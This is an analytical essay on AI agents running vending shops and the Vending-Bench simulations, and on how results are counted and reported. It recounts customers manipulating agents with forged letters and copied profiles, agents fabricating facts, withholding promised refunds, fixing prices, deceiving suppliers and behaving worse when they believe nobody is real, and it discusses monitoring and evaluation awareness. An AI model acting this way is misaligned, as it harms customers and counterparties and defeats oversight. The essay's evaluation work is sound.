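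Wilkins concludes that the idea of an AI agent making anybody a lot of money "remains a fantasy". But in the same weeks, Anthropic's own shops were making modest, steady profits with similar agents. The comparison is rough, because the newsroom's second version had inherited a shop where everything was free. Still, both results are consistent with an agent that can trade with people once they have lost interest in tricking it, but cannot yet withstand people who have just started trying. Graham told the newspaper that the trial represented "enormous progress", which is hard to judge without an earlier newsroom trial for comparison.

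AdExchanger asked why anyone would test the machine on journalists. One reason is that reporters are good at getting people to say things they had not planned to. They were also independent in a way that Anthropic's staff were not, because the newspaper decided which failures to publish.

### The *Fortune* trial

About 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, the agent that bought supplies for a conference the magazine held in June 2026. According to Lichtenberg, Vendo refused requests for firearms, edible insects and marijuana, which is legal in Arizona, where the conference took place. It also rejected a hotel letter that one editor had forged using Claude. The letter named senior *Fortune* staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved.

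Forged documents had worked in the newsroom about six months earlier, so this looks like progress, and newer models may well be harder to fool, but the two trials differed. Vendo had a narrow shopping list, which makes an odd request easier to recognise than in a shop that sells whatever customers want. The forged letter in the *Fortune* trial was also a single attempt, as far as Lichtenberg reports, whereas Long had worked on Claudius for more than 140 messages. Backlund had said in 2025 that Claudius usually resisted short tricks and gave in to long ones. A fair test of improvement would spend as long trying to fool the newer agent.

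Refusals are also hard to score without knowing what the agent should have done. Edible insects are legal food, and an agent that refused every unusual request would resist manipulation but be useless as a shopkeeper. A *Fortune* employee also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. That was sensible if any customer could otherwise close the business with one message. Refusing the same instruction from Andon Labs would be worrying, but the journalists could not test that.

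Vendo's serious failure was losing track of its orders. The volume of requests caused this, and nobody had to deceive it. Journalists who try to fool an agent can also discover that it is disorganised. But their attempts probably added to the number of requests, so the trial does not show how well Vendo would have handled orders from 25 people who only wanted supplies.

### Which customers for which purpose

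Employees and journalists are good customers for testing how well an agent resists pressure, because they are motivated and inventive, and a failure in front of them does little damage. They are a poor test of ordinary demand, because some of their purchases are jokes, and of profit, because it depends on how many of them choose to cause trouble that month.

A company that mainly wants to test how well its agent resists fraud should keep bringing in new testers, since existing ones get bored. It could pay a prize for each success to give them a reason to try dull frauds as well as amusing ones. It should record failed attempts as well as successful ones, and give each tester a separate copy of the agent, so that 70 people provide close to 70 independent tests. It could then put a second group in a shared channel to see how fast a successful trick spreads. Real customers talk to one another,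 so testing people only in isolation would underestimate the damage.

To measure demand and profit, the company would do better to run the shop in a hospital or an accountancy firm, where people pay with their own money and have no professional interest in AI. It should tell customers that an AI runs the shop but not invite them to test it, and exclude the first few months from the results while the novelty wears off. Several small workplaces would be more informative than one large one.

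A mixed group could serve both purposes. Retailers employ mystery shoppers, who pose as customers to check the service. Andon Labs could place a few in an ordinary office and have them make a known number of dishonest requests among the genuine ones. It would know which orders to exclude from the profit, and the agent would face deception about as rarely as a normal shop does and would have less reason to suspect a test. The company could then estimate profit in a new location as the ordinary profit minus A × p × L. It could measure the ordinary profit in the office and use the mystery shoppers to measure p, the share of dishonest requests that succeed. It would still have to learn A, the number of dishonest requests that real customers make, from a shop where people walk in off the street.

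## Counts and incident stories: how results are reported

An incident report describes one notable event, such as an agent agreeing to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. A count is the number of such events, and a rate is that count divided by the number of times one could have happened. Andon Labs and Anthropic have published many incident reports about their shops, a few counts, and hardly any rates.

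Andon Labs gathered the early incidents in its safety report of August 2025, which opens by listing seven vending machines, six language models, more than 500 users and more than $14,000 in sales. The sales come to about $2,000 a machine, but the company did not say how long each machine had been open, so readers can't easily tell whether that is a lot. Each machine would have averaged about $83 a week if all seven had been open since mid-March, when the chart of the first shop begins, or about $333 a week if they had been open for six weeks on average.

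### How Andon Labs watched the agents

In the summer of 2025 there were still few enough shops that staff could read almost every exchange with a customer in Slack. The agents also produced messages to one another, tool calls and written reasoning, far more than anyone could read. Andon Labs therefore had other language models check this material as it appeared and report anything clearly harmful or unintended. To save money, it showed each model only a short window of messages. The windows overlapped so that an exchange cut off at the end of one would appear whole in the next.

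Lies are hard to detect from a short stretch of messages. If an agent tells a customer on Thursday that it ordered a metal cube on Monday, a model that sees only Thursday's messages cannot check the claim. Andon Labs therefore periodically exported the full history in much larger chunks and gave them to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

The company also sent each agent a daily message asking it to reflect on its goals and actions. It told agents that ran on reasoning models to write a summary of their reasoning, because some would otherwise have produced only tool calls. Andon Labs acknowledged that a more capable model might realise which text people were monitoring and keep its real motives out of it.

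Andon Labs has not published an estimate of how many incidents this system missed, though one would be fairly easy to make. Suppose people find 20 incidents, the models find 15 without seeing the people's list, and 10 are on both lists. The models have caught half of the incidents that people found. If they also caught half of all incidents, the true total is about 30. The two searches together found 25, so they missed about five. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate would be too low if some incidents, such as a convincing lie, are hard for both people and models to notice.

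### The findings of August 2025

None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened. But Project Vend's shops began to make steady profits that October.

The company described all its agents as very sycophantic. They gave discounts after explicit instructions not to, and promised prices that were too low. One agent created a board of directors for itself and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. Another added "trust" and "business" scores to every message at a customer's request, then seemed to prioritize these scores over profit.

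Eagerness to please also led agents to make things up. When Backlund questioned the GPT-5 agent about its imaginary script for filling Amazon baskets, it named the script and listed its inputs. When he threatened to replace its model or shut it down, it promised to stop using the script but didn't admit that the script didn't exist. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, told Petersson that a team of four set the shop's prices, and gave him their names. An agent on the same model made up a monthly safety inspection, including a link to the document and a note about repaired hinges.

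Andon Labs found it hard to distinguish deception from forgetfulness or error. The written reasoning helps in the two gpt-oss-20b cases. Before naming the pricing team, the model wrote that it had no names to give and should not fabricate real ones, then chose generic ones. Andon Labs published no reasoning for the Amazon script, so it is less clear whether GPT-5 was lying or confused.

Many models also drifted into grandiose language, especially when agents wrote to each other. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, the AI chief executive called the idea an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION" in a message. In extreme cases, the sense of urgency grew until the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. But the company saw no agent act on this language. No agent tried to collect sensitive information from customers or refused maintenance or shutdown. In the one shop with an AI chief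 executive, the agents below it never tried to overrule its decisions.

### What an incident report leaves out

An incident report can show how a failure happened. The shop's accounts would probably show very little of the Happy Hour described earlier, because the agent cancelled the orders, but the messages show each step by which the promotion turned into free credit. An incident report can also reveal a failure that nobody had listed. Customers copied an employee's Slack profile to get $5 MacBooks, and that one incident is enough reason for anyone building a similar shop to identify people by something other than their display names.

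These reports are much less useful for comparing the models. Of the eight numbered examples that Andon Labs published, five feature Claude Sonnet 4, two feature gpt-oss-20b and one features GPT-5. The other three of the six models do not appear. Sonnet 4 may appear most often simply because it did most of the work. If it handled 5,000 conversations and gpt-oss-20b handled 200, Sonnet 4 would have one published incident per 1,000 conversations and gpt-oss-20b would have ten.

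The examples also depend on who asked. In all three cases of fabrication, Backlund or Petersson was questioning the agent. A customer who wants a drink is unlikely to ask for the latest safety inspection, so these cases show what agents do when a founder probes them, but very little about how often they mislead customers. Andon Labs wrote that practically all the deception it had found was of this kind, made up to please someone, but did not give the number of cases.

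In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that a raw count is hard to interpret because it mixes how readily people report incidents, how much they use the system, and how often use leads to harm. They propose asking a question in a fixed form: among certain subjects that have a certain opportunity, how many events occur in a given period? For an office shop, the question might be, "Of the conversations each month in which a customer asks for a price below cost, in how many does the agent agree?"

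### Losses that existed only on paper

The Happy Hour agent estimated that filling its orders, including the Cybertruck a customer had paid $1 for, would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40. The projected loss was more than 490 times the roughly $1,001 in its account and about 35 times the sales of all seven machines. A person still had to complete every purchase, and nobody at Andon Labs was going to buy the Cybertruck.

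The $50,000 credit sale is similar. Andon Labs called it effectively a direct loss of $49,000, but the customer received only a promise of future goods, which the shop could not have supplied. The value of that promise also depends on the prices used. At Happy Hour prices, a Cybertruck would have used only $1 of the remaining $48,987 in credit.

Both episodes are good evidence of terrible judgement, but the size of the figures adds almost nothing to that evidence, since selling a $30 cube for $1 is the same kind of mistake. Anyone deciding how much money to give an agent would learn more from the cash the shop actually lost and the most it could have lost if nobody had intervened. With no borrowing and about $1,001 in the account, the shop could have lost at most about $1,001. Andon Labs gave neither figure, so the episodes should not be counted with the first shop's loss of a little over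 $200, which was real money.

### What zero refusals can show

Andon Labs had seen no agent refuse to shut down. If an agent refuses with probability p on each independent occasion, the chance of seeing no refusals in n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If each of the 500 users counts as an independent test, p could be as high as about 0.6%. If each of the seven machines counts as one test, it could be as high as about 35%. (The shortcut of 3/n used earlier gives 43% for seven machines, because it works well only when n is fairly large.)

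The appropriate number depends on what would make an agent refuse. If refusal depends on the particular conversation, there might have been hundreds of tests. If it depends mainly on the model and the scaffold, everyone who uses a machine would see the same behaviour, so there were at most seven tests. Even a refusal rate of 0.6% per user would mean a refusal on about a third of the machines, because each machine had about 70 users.

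The refusal rate depends on how many times somebody asked an agent to shut down. Andon Labs did not publish that number, and the counts of users and machines are only stand-ins for it. If the staff asked ten times and the agent never refused, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 26%. If they always stopped the program from outside, without asking the agent, it never had a chance to refuse, and the count of zero refusals gives no information about how often it would.

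A count of refusals also depends on how a refusal is defined. Vendo refused to shut down when a *Fortune* employee asked, which visibly gave Petersson pause, according to Lichtenberg. That would count if the definition covers requests from anyone, but not if it covers only instructions from the agent's operator. Andon Labs would need to choose a definition before counting.

A host of Latent Space raised a related doubt about Andon Labs' simulations, suggesting that some findings about Claude models' behaviour came from a sample of one. Petersson replied that the sample size depends on what you count, since the company runs each model about ten times and each run contains hundreds of millions of tokens. But the tokens in a run are far from independent. An agent that agrees to fix prices in its first month will probably still be fixing them in its sixth, so ten runs are much closer to ten observations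 than to billions. Petersson's better argument was that the behaviour recurred in several Claude models and almost never appeared in recent models from OpenAI and Google.

### Checking the agent's own figures

Some of the numbers in these accounts come from the agents themselves. For example, in a message that Anthropic published, the AI manager, Seymour Cash, miscalculated the gap to the revenue target. The correct figure was $12,350.80, about $64 more than Seymour stated.

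Seymour may have subtracted incorrectly, or it may have taken the revenue and the gap from different times, since a few more sales could explain the difference. Someone with the payment records could find out in minutes, but a reader of the message cannot. The error would not have changed any decision, but if a manager's figures can be wrong in a message Anthropic chose to publish, readers have reason not to take the figures in the other messages on trust.

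The Happy Hour agent seems to have made a more serious error. In its urgent message to Andon Labs, it listed $1,000 from the customer who bought the credits as a "major cash injection" and warned that the shop might go bankrupt without it. That customer had paid with the new credit, so the cash apparently never arrived. Anyone who relied on the message would have thought the shop was safer than it was.

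An auditor should therefore take sales from the payment system, purchases from retailers' confirmations and stock from a physical count. Records that don't involve money need outside checks too. The report of the invented safety inspection had a date, a location, findings and a date for the next visit, and it would have looked normal in a folder of real reports.

### How the newsroom trial became a database entry

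Researchers who want to count AI failures often use public collections of incidents, and at least two of these include the trial at the *Wall Street Journal*. The AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit articles and human editors review them, lists it as incident 1313. The entry is based on a single article, published by the newspaper itself. The entry uses the article's publication date, about a month after the machine arrived, because the article did not make clear when the losses began.

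The entry names the *Wall Street Journal* and Andon Labs as both the alleged deployers of the system and the parties it harmed. An automatic classifier put the incident under lack of capability or robustness and marked the outcome as unintentional. This describes the agent fairly, but the newspaper had invited its staff to make the shop fail, and it got a popular story when they did. A reader who saw only the classification might think a business had trusted an AI system and been harmed as a result.

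The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor in which language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. In the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, a model wrote both the summary and the reason for calling the trial an incident, which was that the agent's decisions about prices and sales had led directly to financial loss. A notice on the page says its contents should not be taken as the OECD's official view. The entry puts the loss at more than $1,000. It adds one to the monitor's total although it covers offices and newsrooms together, while the AI Incident Database's entry, which also adds one to its collection's total, covers only the newsroom.

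Mengesha and colleagues report 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also held 5,312 hazards. Some entries in the AI Incident Database concern a single suicide, and one describes a chatbot giving away snacks. The OECD monitor can count one event several times, because its software processes news in a rolling four-day window and may treat a later article as a new event.

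Before an incident reaches a database, someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it relevant. Mengesha and colleagues expect dramatic, novel events in English to get through most easily. The AI Incident Database's coverage of the office shops fits this well. Its page for Andon Labs lists only the newsroom trial, which involved a national newspaper, and none of the examples from the company's own safety report. The $5 MacBooks might well qualify too, because the database accepts near misses.

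*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring against AI failures, public attention increases the number of reports, while familiarity later reduces coverage of each incident. If fewer shop incidents are reported in 2027 than in 2025, the agents may have improved, or editors may have lost interest in such stories.

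A database entry is also usually too brief to explain a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that most entries contain only high-level information, enough for broad classification, and that outsiders cannot investigate incidents that developers keep in internal files. Andon Labs gave more detail, publishing messages and some of the agents' reasoning, although it shortened the conversations and changed the names. Its report and Anthropic's later one seem to describe some of the same machines, so anyone adding up incidents from both would have to check for duplicates.

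### Are the stories publicity?

Some critics think the main purpose of these projects is to attract attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls Andon Labs' public shop a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing. He admits that his own coverage helps the company and that the shop may foreshadow real businesses. Ploum (2025), a writer and engineer, calls the newsroom story "pure advertising" for both Anthropic and the newspaper in *Prepare for That Stupid World*. He argues that readers of a funny failure learn that AI needs improvement but will be everywhere anyway. He adds that automatic snack machines have worked for nearly a century and that people still had to stock this one, so the chatbot added expense and mistakes but no value.

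An AI shopkeeper can teach people something about agents, which a conventional vending machine cannot, even if Ploum is right that the newsroom did not need one. But owners who run a shop as an experiment should report it as one. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot complained that the public shop had not been set up to produce proper results, and the complaint also applies to much of the reporting on the office shops.

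The founders say they want the public to notice. Petersson argues in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that most people think AI systems are just chatbots, and that a real shop shows them otherwise. He told Latent Space that society cannot make intelligent decisions about AI unless it knows this, and that a proposal to pause AI development sounds ridiculous to anyone who has only a chatbot in mind. He also said that reducing a long run to one number wastes everything that led up to it. The cancelled Happy Hour supports his point, because a final balance would not have shown it.

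None of this requires Andon Labs to publish the funniest incidents, but attention is good for its business. Sources reports that the company makes most of its money by testing models for AI companies before release. On Latent Space, Backlund advised others who want such work to publish a good test, try to get it noticed and then approach a company. Petersson said he and his colleagues used to ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whether the logs of a new model's simulated business contained anything interesting enough to tweet about. For earlier models, the answer was usually disappointing. Searching logs for interesting incidents is a reasonable way to find new kinds of failure, but it shows very little about what agents normally do.

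The publicity motive is therefore a good reason to doubt that the published incidents are typical, but a weaker reason to doubt that they happened, because customers saw many of them in Slack and the newspaper reported the incidents at its own shop. Andon Labs has also published findings that are unlikely to have pleased an important client. Petersson told Sources that in simulations, Claude models lied to suppliers and fixed prices far more often than rival models did.

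Andon Labs could answer much of the criticism by publishing ten randomly chosen conversations alongside the ten most striking ones. The random ones would show readers how much of the agent's work is dull, which is probably most of it.

### A minimum report

A few more figures would make accounts of different shops comparable. A machine-week is one machine trading for one week. A conversation should mean all the messages about one request, so that an exchange of 140 messages counts once. The company should report every figure separately for each model and scaffold, and include zeros with the number of attempts. Much of the information is already in Slack and the payment records, but someone would have to log interventions as they happen.

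| What to report | What it allows a reader to do | What Andon Labs gave in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-weeks | Compare shops that were open for different lengths of time | Seven machines, without dates |
| Conversations | Turn counts into rates | More than 500 users |
| Margin after all costs, including model use and human labour | Judge whether the business pays | More than $14,000 in sales and no meaningful profit |
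| Human interventions, by type and amount of money | Estimate what the agent would have done alone | "Regular intervention", with a few examples |
| Incidents per conversation, by a definition fixed in advance | Compare models, and see whether they improve | Eight numbered examples and general statements about frequency |
| How the company chose the published incidents | Judge whether they are typical | No stated rule |

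## Repeated simulation compared with the real shop

A simulation easily provides most of the figures missing from accounts of the office shops. Every run covers the same period, software records every sale, and nobody steps in to stop a bad purchase. Andon Labs' current simulation, Vending-Bench 2, gives each model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make money. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Every model receives the same prompt, which states that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. Andon Labs usually runs each model five times and averages the final balances.

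### What changed when the shop became real

Andon Labs reused much of its first simulation's code for the office, but it replaced almost everything the agent had to deal with.

| Part of the business | First simulation | First office shop |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula sets daily sales from price, weekday, season and weather | Employees browse, haggle, complain and ask for things |
| Suppliers | A language model writes their emails | Andon Labs' staff play the wholesaler |
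| Physical work | A second agent fills the machine and collects the cash | People do it |
| Time | It moves forward when the agent acts | It passes whether or not the agent is ready |
| Money | A number in a program | Customers' own money |

An important difference between the simulations and the real shop was how time passed. In the simulation that Backlund and Petersson described, using a tool moved the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and time stopped while the agent decided what to do. In Vending-Bench 2, new email arrives only overnight, so the agent never has ten customers writing to it while it is trying to place an order. In the office, handling such interruptions was a large part of the job.

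### What repeated runs measure better

A single run can easily mislead. In the 2025 simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more on average than OpenAI's o3-mini, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. If Andon Labs had run each model only once, as an office does, there would have been a 32% chance (0.4 × 0.8) at those rates that o3-mini would grow its business and Sonnet would not. Readers would then have picked the model that earned less on average.

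Repetition also makes it possible to rank models, with some idea of which gaps are real. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 has an average of $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 has $10,937 ± $1,181. If the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, the standard error of the difference is

√(2,094²/5 + 1,181²/5) ≈ $1,075

The actual difference is $245, so the two models are effectively tied. GPT-6 Astra, at $15,515 ± $1,074, leads Opus 5 by about four times the corresponding error, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

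The models have improved quickly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 beat its rivals with just over $8,000, as Futurism reported. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September, gives the following averages. The last column is from Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version in which each model runs its own machine at the same location and can email and trade with the others.

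| Model | Alone | In competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Did not take part |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Did not take part |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The competition averages come from only four games, so the $164 difference between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 means very little. Balances from different rounds of the Arena are not comparable, because the opponents change. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly reported that Opus 5 had finished a competition in July with the highest average balance, $11,182, which was its average when it played alone. In the July competition it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, according to TechFeed.

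A simulation is also much better at isolating the effect of one change. When Claude Opus 4.8 earned surprisingly little, Andon Labs ran it again with its reasoning effort lowered from "Max" to "High", and it did much better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that the extra reasoning had filled up the context window, so the agent had to compress its history more than twice as often and forgot more. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the effect of the setting is fairly certain because everything else stayed the same, which would not be true of two phases of an office shop. The same change made little difference to Claude Fable 5, the next model the company tested.

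Disasters in a simulation also cost only computing time. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid a supplier more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership", nine times what Claudius had when it opened its shop. But five runs are too few to find rare disasters. If something happens in one run out of 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. It would take 299 runs to have a 95% chance.

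### What the simulation had left out

Custom orders became the office shop's main business. The first simulation could not have predicted this, however many times it was run, because its customers could buy only what was already in the machine. A thousand runs would have given a very precise estimate of how well a model runs a shop without custom orders, which was not the kind of shop the office wanted.

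Most of the other surprises also came from people doing things the simulation didn't allow, such as copying a staff member's Slack profile or repeating a colleague's successful plea for a discount. Someone building a simulation probably wouldn't have included the flaw that made the copied profiles work. The simulation also lacked the laws that the onion contract and the job offer conflicted with, and a human helper who might be slow to make a refund.

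Andon Labs has since added some of what it learned to the simulation. Vending-Bench 2 includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late deliveries, trusted suppliers who go out of business, and unhappy customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs doesn't list custom orders among the additions, so even the improved simulation is closer to the business the founders planned than to the one they ended up with.

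A simulation could in principle include special orders, fake profiles and a labour inspector, but it is hard to know beforehand that they belong there. The real shop is therefore most useful for finding out what to simulate, and the simulation is then better for measuring how often an agent mishandles it. However, a simulation that included the tungsten cubes and forged board documents seen at Anthropic's office and the *Wall Street Journal* would be realistic for few other workplaces.

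### Generous in the office, ruthless in the simulation

The simulations and the real shop differ most in how the agents treated people. The office agents gave away discounts, refunds and stock in 2025, while the Claude models that Andon Labs tested in simulation in 2026 often had nearly the opposite fault.

The founders told Latent Space that Opus 4.6 was the first model that concerned them. It promised a simulated customer a $3.50 refund for a faulty product, reasoned that it could skip the payment because "every dollar matters", and never paid. It also exploited another agent's desperate situation and repeatedly arranged with competitors to keep prices high. Claude Mythos Preview went further by turning a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatening to cut off its supply and dictating its prices.

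In May 2026, Andon Labs found no deception of this kind in Opus 4.8, a later model, although it still fixed prices and raised those of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to one arrangement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in June, describes a partial return to the earlier behaviour. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and it was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did.

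In some of the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The five Arena runs show a gap in the same direction, which makes a real difference more likely.

Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals in July, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also made up offers from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Yet Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Both findings could be true if the two companies tested for deception in different situations.

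The pattern had changed again by September, when Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not fix prices but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. At least in dealings with suppliers, it was no longer true that OpenAI's models behaved well and only Claude had this problem, as Petersson had said a few months earlier.

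### Why the conduct differed

The simplest explanation is that these were different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in both settings. It ran the office shop in late 2025, when the agents were still approving far too many exceptions. In the simulation it turned down a chance to fix prices, reasoning that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". It was well-meaning in both, which suggests that the ruthlessness began with later models. This would fit Petersson's view that newer training methods have made models less like assistants.

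It would be even more useful to know how a model that was ruthless in the simulation behaves in a real office. By June 2026, the shop at Anthropic was running on the latest Sonnet model, and Petersson named Sonnet 4.6 among the models that had misbehaved in the simulation. If the shop was using Sonnet 4.6, a model that had fixed prices in the simulation was also running the real shop. The founders mentioned no lies or withheld refunds in the office, but they didn't say how often they had looked for them.

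The shop also gave its agent fewer chances to misbehave. Claudius had no competitor to fix prices with, since no other agent ran the free staff fridge. In the 2025 set-up, a person at Andon Labs made the refunds, so an agent could not promise to return money and then keep it. A customer who did not get a refund could also complain in a Slack channel full of colleagues, whereas the simulated customer with the faulty product had no way to punish the lie. The accounts of the office shop mention no cartels or stolen refunds, but this is very weak evidence that an agent would avoid them.

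The prompts differed as well. Anthropic told Claudius to generate profits by stocking popular products, while the simulation's prompt tells the model that only its final balance counts. Petersson said the misconduct stopped when Andon Labs told models it would score them only on how ethical they were. But the prompt cannot explain why GPT-5.5 refused when Fable 5, which had the same instructions, proposed fixing prices. Seymour Cash's leniency also showed that a demanding prompt was not enough to make the 2025 models ruthless.

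Part of the difference probably comes from whom the agent deals with. Vending-Bench 2's suppliers quote unreasonable prices and sometimes try to deliver something worse than they promised, and even the honest ones bargain hard. An agent might be tough on a supplier who is trying to cheat it but soft on a colleague who wants a discount. Contact with rivals also gives it more opportunities to collude. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But the share of its emails that tried to coordinate prices was more than twice as high, so the extra contact does not fully explain its attempts to collude.

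These explanations are compatible, and Andon Labs could separate some of them fairly easily. It could run Sonnet 4.5 and a 2026 model in the simulation with both the office prompt and the usual one, keeping the customers and suppliers the same. If the newer model lied under both prompts and Sonnet 4.5 lied under neither, the prompt would matter less than the model.

### When the model knows that nobody is there

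Another possible explanation is evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which also affects how far any simulation can be trusted. In these experiments the term covers two beliefs, and a model may hold one without the other. The first is that someone is judging its behaviour, which is a reason to behave well. The second is that the customers and suppliers do not exist, which could be a reason not to care what happens to them.

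The written reasoning contains examples of both. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes excused price-fixing on similar grounds, but at other times decided against it because the simulation might punish collusion. Both are troubling, because even the refusals depended on the risk of punishment, and an agent that was sure nobody would catch it might not have refused.

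Andon Labs also tested the effect directly by telling the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. Backlund told Latent Space that the model then did even more bad things, which he thought was probably to be expected. This is stronger evidence than the quotations because the company changed the prompt and observed the result.

The reason the sentence had that effect is less clear. Telling an agent that nobody can get hurt gives it information about its situation, but it can also sound like permission to behave badly. To separate these effects, Andon Labs could try one prompt that permits underhanded tactics without mentioning a simulation, and another that mentions the simulation but asks the model to behave exactly as it would with real customers.

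Petersson is not sure that models can tell a game from real life, and said he would not want to bet on it. His doubt bears on the objection, which some people would make, that none of this matters because there is nothing wrong with lying in a game. In a thought experiment, he asks whether a model should kill someone in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* if a user tells it to. We don't worry when a person does so, because we know that the person can tell the game from real life.

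Backlund added that developers train models in many simulations while telling them that they are in the real world. The models have become extremely good at noticing that this is false. The founders run real shops partly to find out whether a model running a real business will recognise that the business is real and act ethically, or assume that it is another simulation.

A little arithmetic shows how much could depend on this. Suppose a model treats its situation as simulated in a share s of cases. It cheats at a rate a when it does and at a rate b when it does not, so its overall rate of cheating is

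s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model cheats 40% of the time when it believes it is in a simulation and 5% of the time when it believes the shop is real. If it recognizes a simulation 80% of the time, it will cheat in 33% of simulated cases. If it mistakes a real shop for a simulation 10% of the time, it will cheat in 8.5% of real cases, so the simulated rate will be about four times the real one. But if it makes that mistake half the time, the real rate will be 22.5%. Simulated runs can't measure how often a model makes this mistake in a real shop.

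An office shop may not reveal it very well either, because customers with implausible stories can make the shop look like a test too. Developers often tell their agents that something is only a test, as one of the podcast's hosts admitted doing, so an agent in a real shop might hear the same from a customer. A recent model has probably also read about Claudius, which named its real business "Vendings and Stuff". The simulated company in Vending-Bench 2 has the same name, so an agent running a vending machine under that name would have good reason to suspect a test.

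The office shop still has one clear advantage over simulation because the agent's actions affect real people. If the agent decides that its customers are imaginary and keeps their money, they lose it and can report the loss. But the agent's suspicion may affect its behaviour, so the result would apply to an ordinary business only if the agent were about as suspicious there as in the office, and nobody has measured whether it would be.

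### A simulation built from sales records

Researchers can also make a simulation more realistic without opening a shop. In Vending-Bench, a language model supplied the basic figures for demand, such as how many cans of a drink customers would buy at a normal price. AutoVend, the October 2026 simulation of 20 machines, instead takes much of this from six months of real orders, in which customers bought 220,128 items from 99 machines run by a commercial vending company.

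The researchers then checked the simulated customers against sales data they had held back. They re-estimated demand using only earlier records, reconstructed what was on the shelves of 67 real machines over the next eight weeks, and simulated customers shopping from those shelves 100 times. *AutoVend* reports that total simulated sales came within 0.7% of the real total.

That figure sounds better than it is, because a machine that sold too much in the simulation could cancel out one that sold too little. The paper also gives an error that does not cancel out:

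sum of |real sales − simulated sales| ÷ sum of real sales

When each machine's sales in each week are counted separately, the simulation's error was 47%, so it was often far off for a particular machine and week. It still did better than assuming that each machine would keep selling its average for the previous four weeks, which gave an error of 56%. Within a machine, the typical correlation between the simulated and real rankings of products was 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simulation therefore gives a fairly good idea of which products sell, but it isn't accurate enough to use for ordering next week's stock.

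The biggest gap is in how customers respond to prices. The developers chose those responses without checking them against the records. In AutoVend, raising a product's price by 10% makes it 20% to 28% less attractive, depending on the kind of site. The best price for an agent to charge depends heavily on that number, so AutoVend is better evidence about an agent's stocking decisions than about its pricing.

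AutoVend's customers also never write to the agent. They cannot ask for a metal cube, claim to be its boss or tell it a sad story, so AutoVend is realistic only about sales from the shelf. Andon Labs has thousands of real customer messages in Slack. It could use the earlier ones to build simulated customers that write to the agent, then check against later months whether they obtain discounts about as often as the real customers did.

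### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

The most direct way to test how well a simulation predicts performance in a real shop would be to run the same models in both, using several comparable shops, and see whether the models that do well in one also do well in the other. No one appears to have published such a study.

Andon Labs' test of December 2026, in which models started real businesses with real money, is at best a partial substitute. The best strategy over its 77 hours was evidently to do very little, whereas a model that did very little for a simulated year would pay the daily fee until its money ran out. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished first by losing the least, an average of $89 per business, without making a single sale. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs lists one business in the test that made four sales and lost $177, and another that made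 none and lost $18. An earlier Astra model leads the simulation, but the agreement at the top of the two rankings is probably a coincidence. Two unrelated rankings of three models have the same winner a third of the time.

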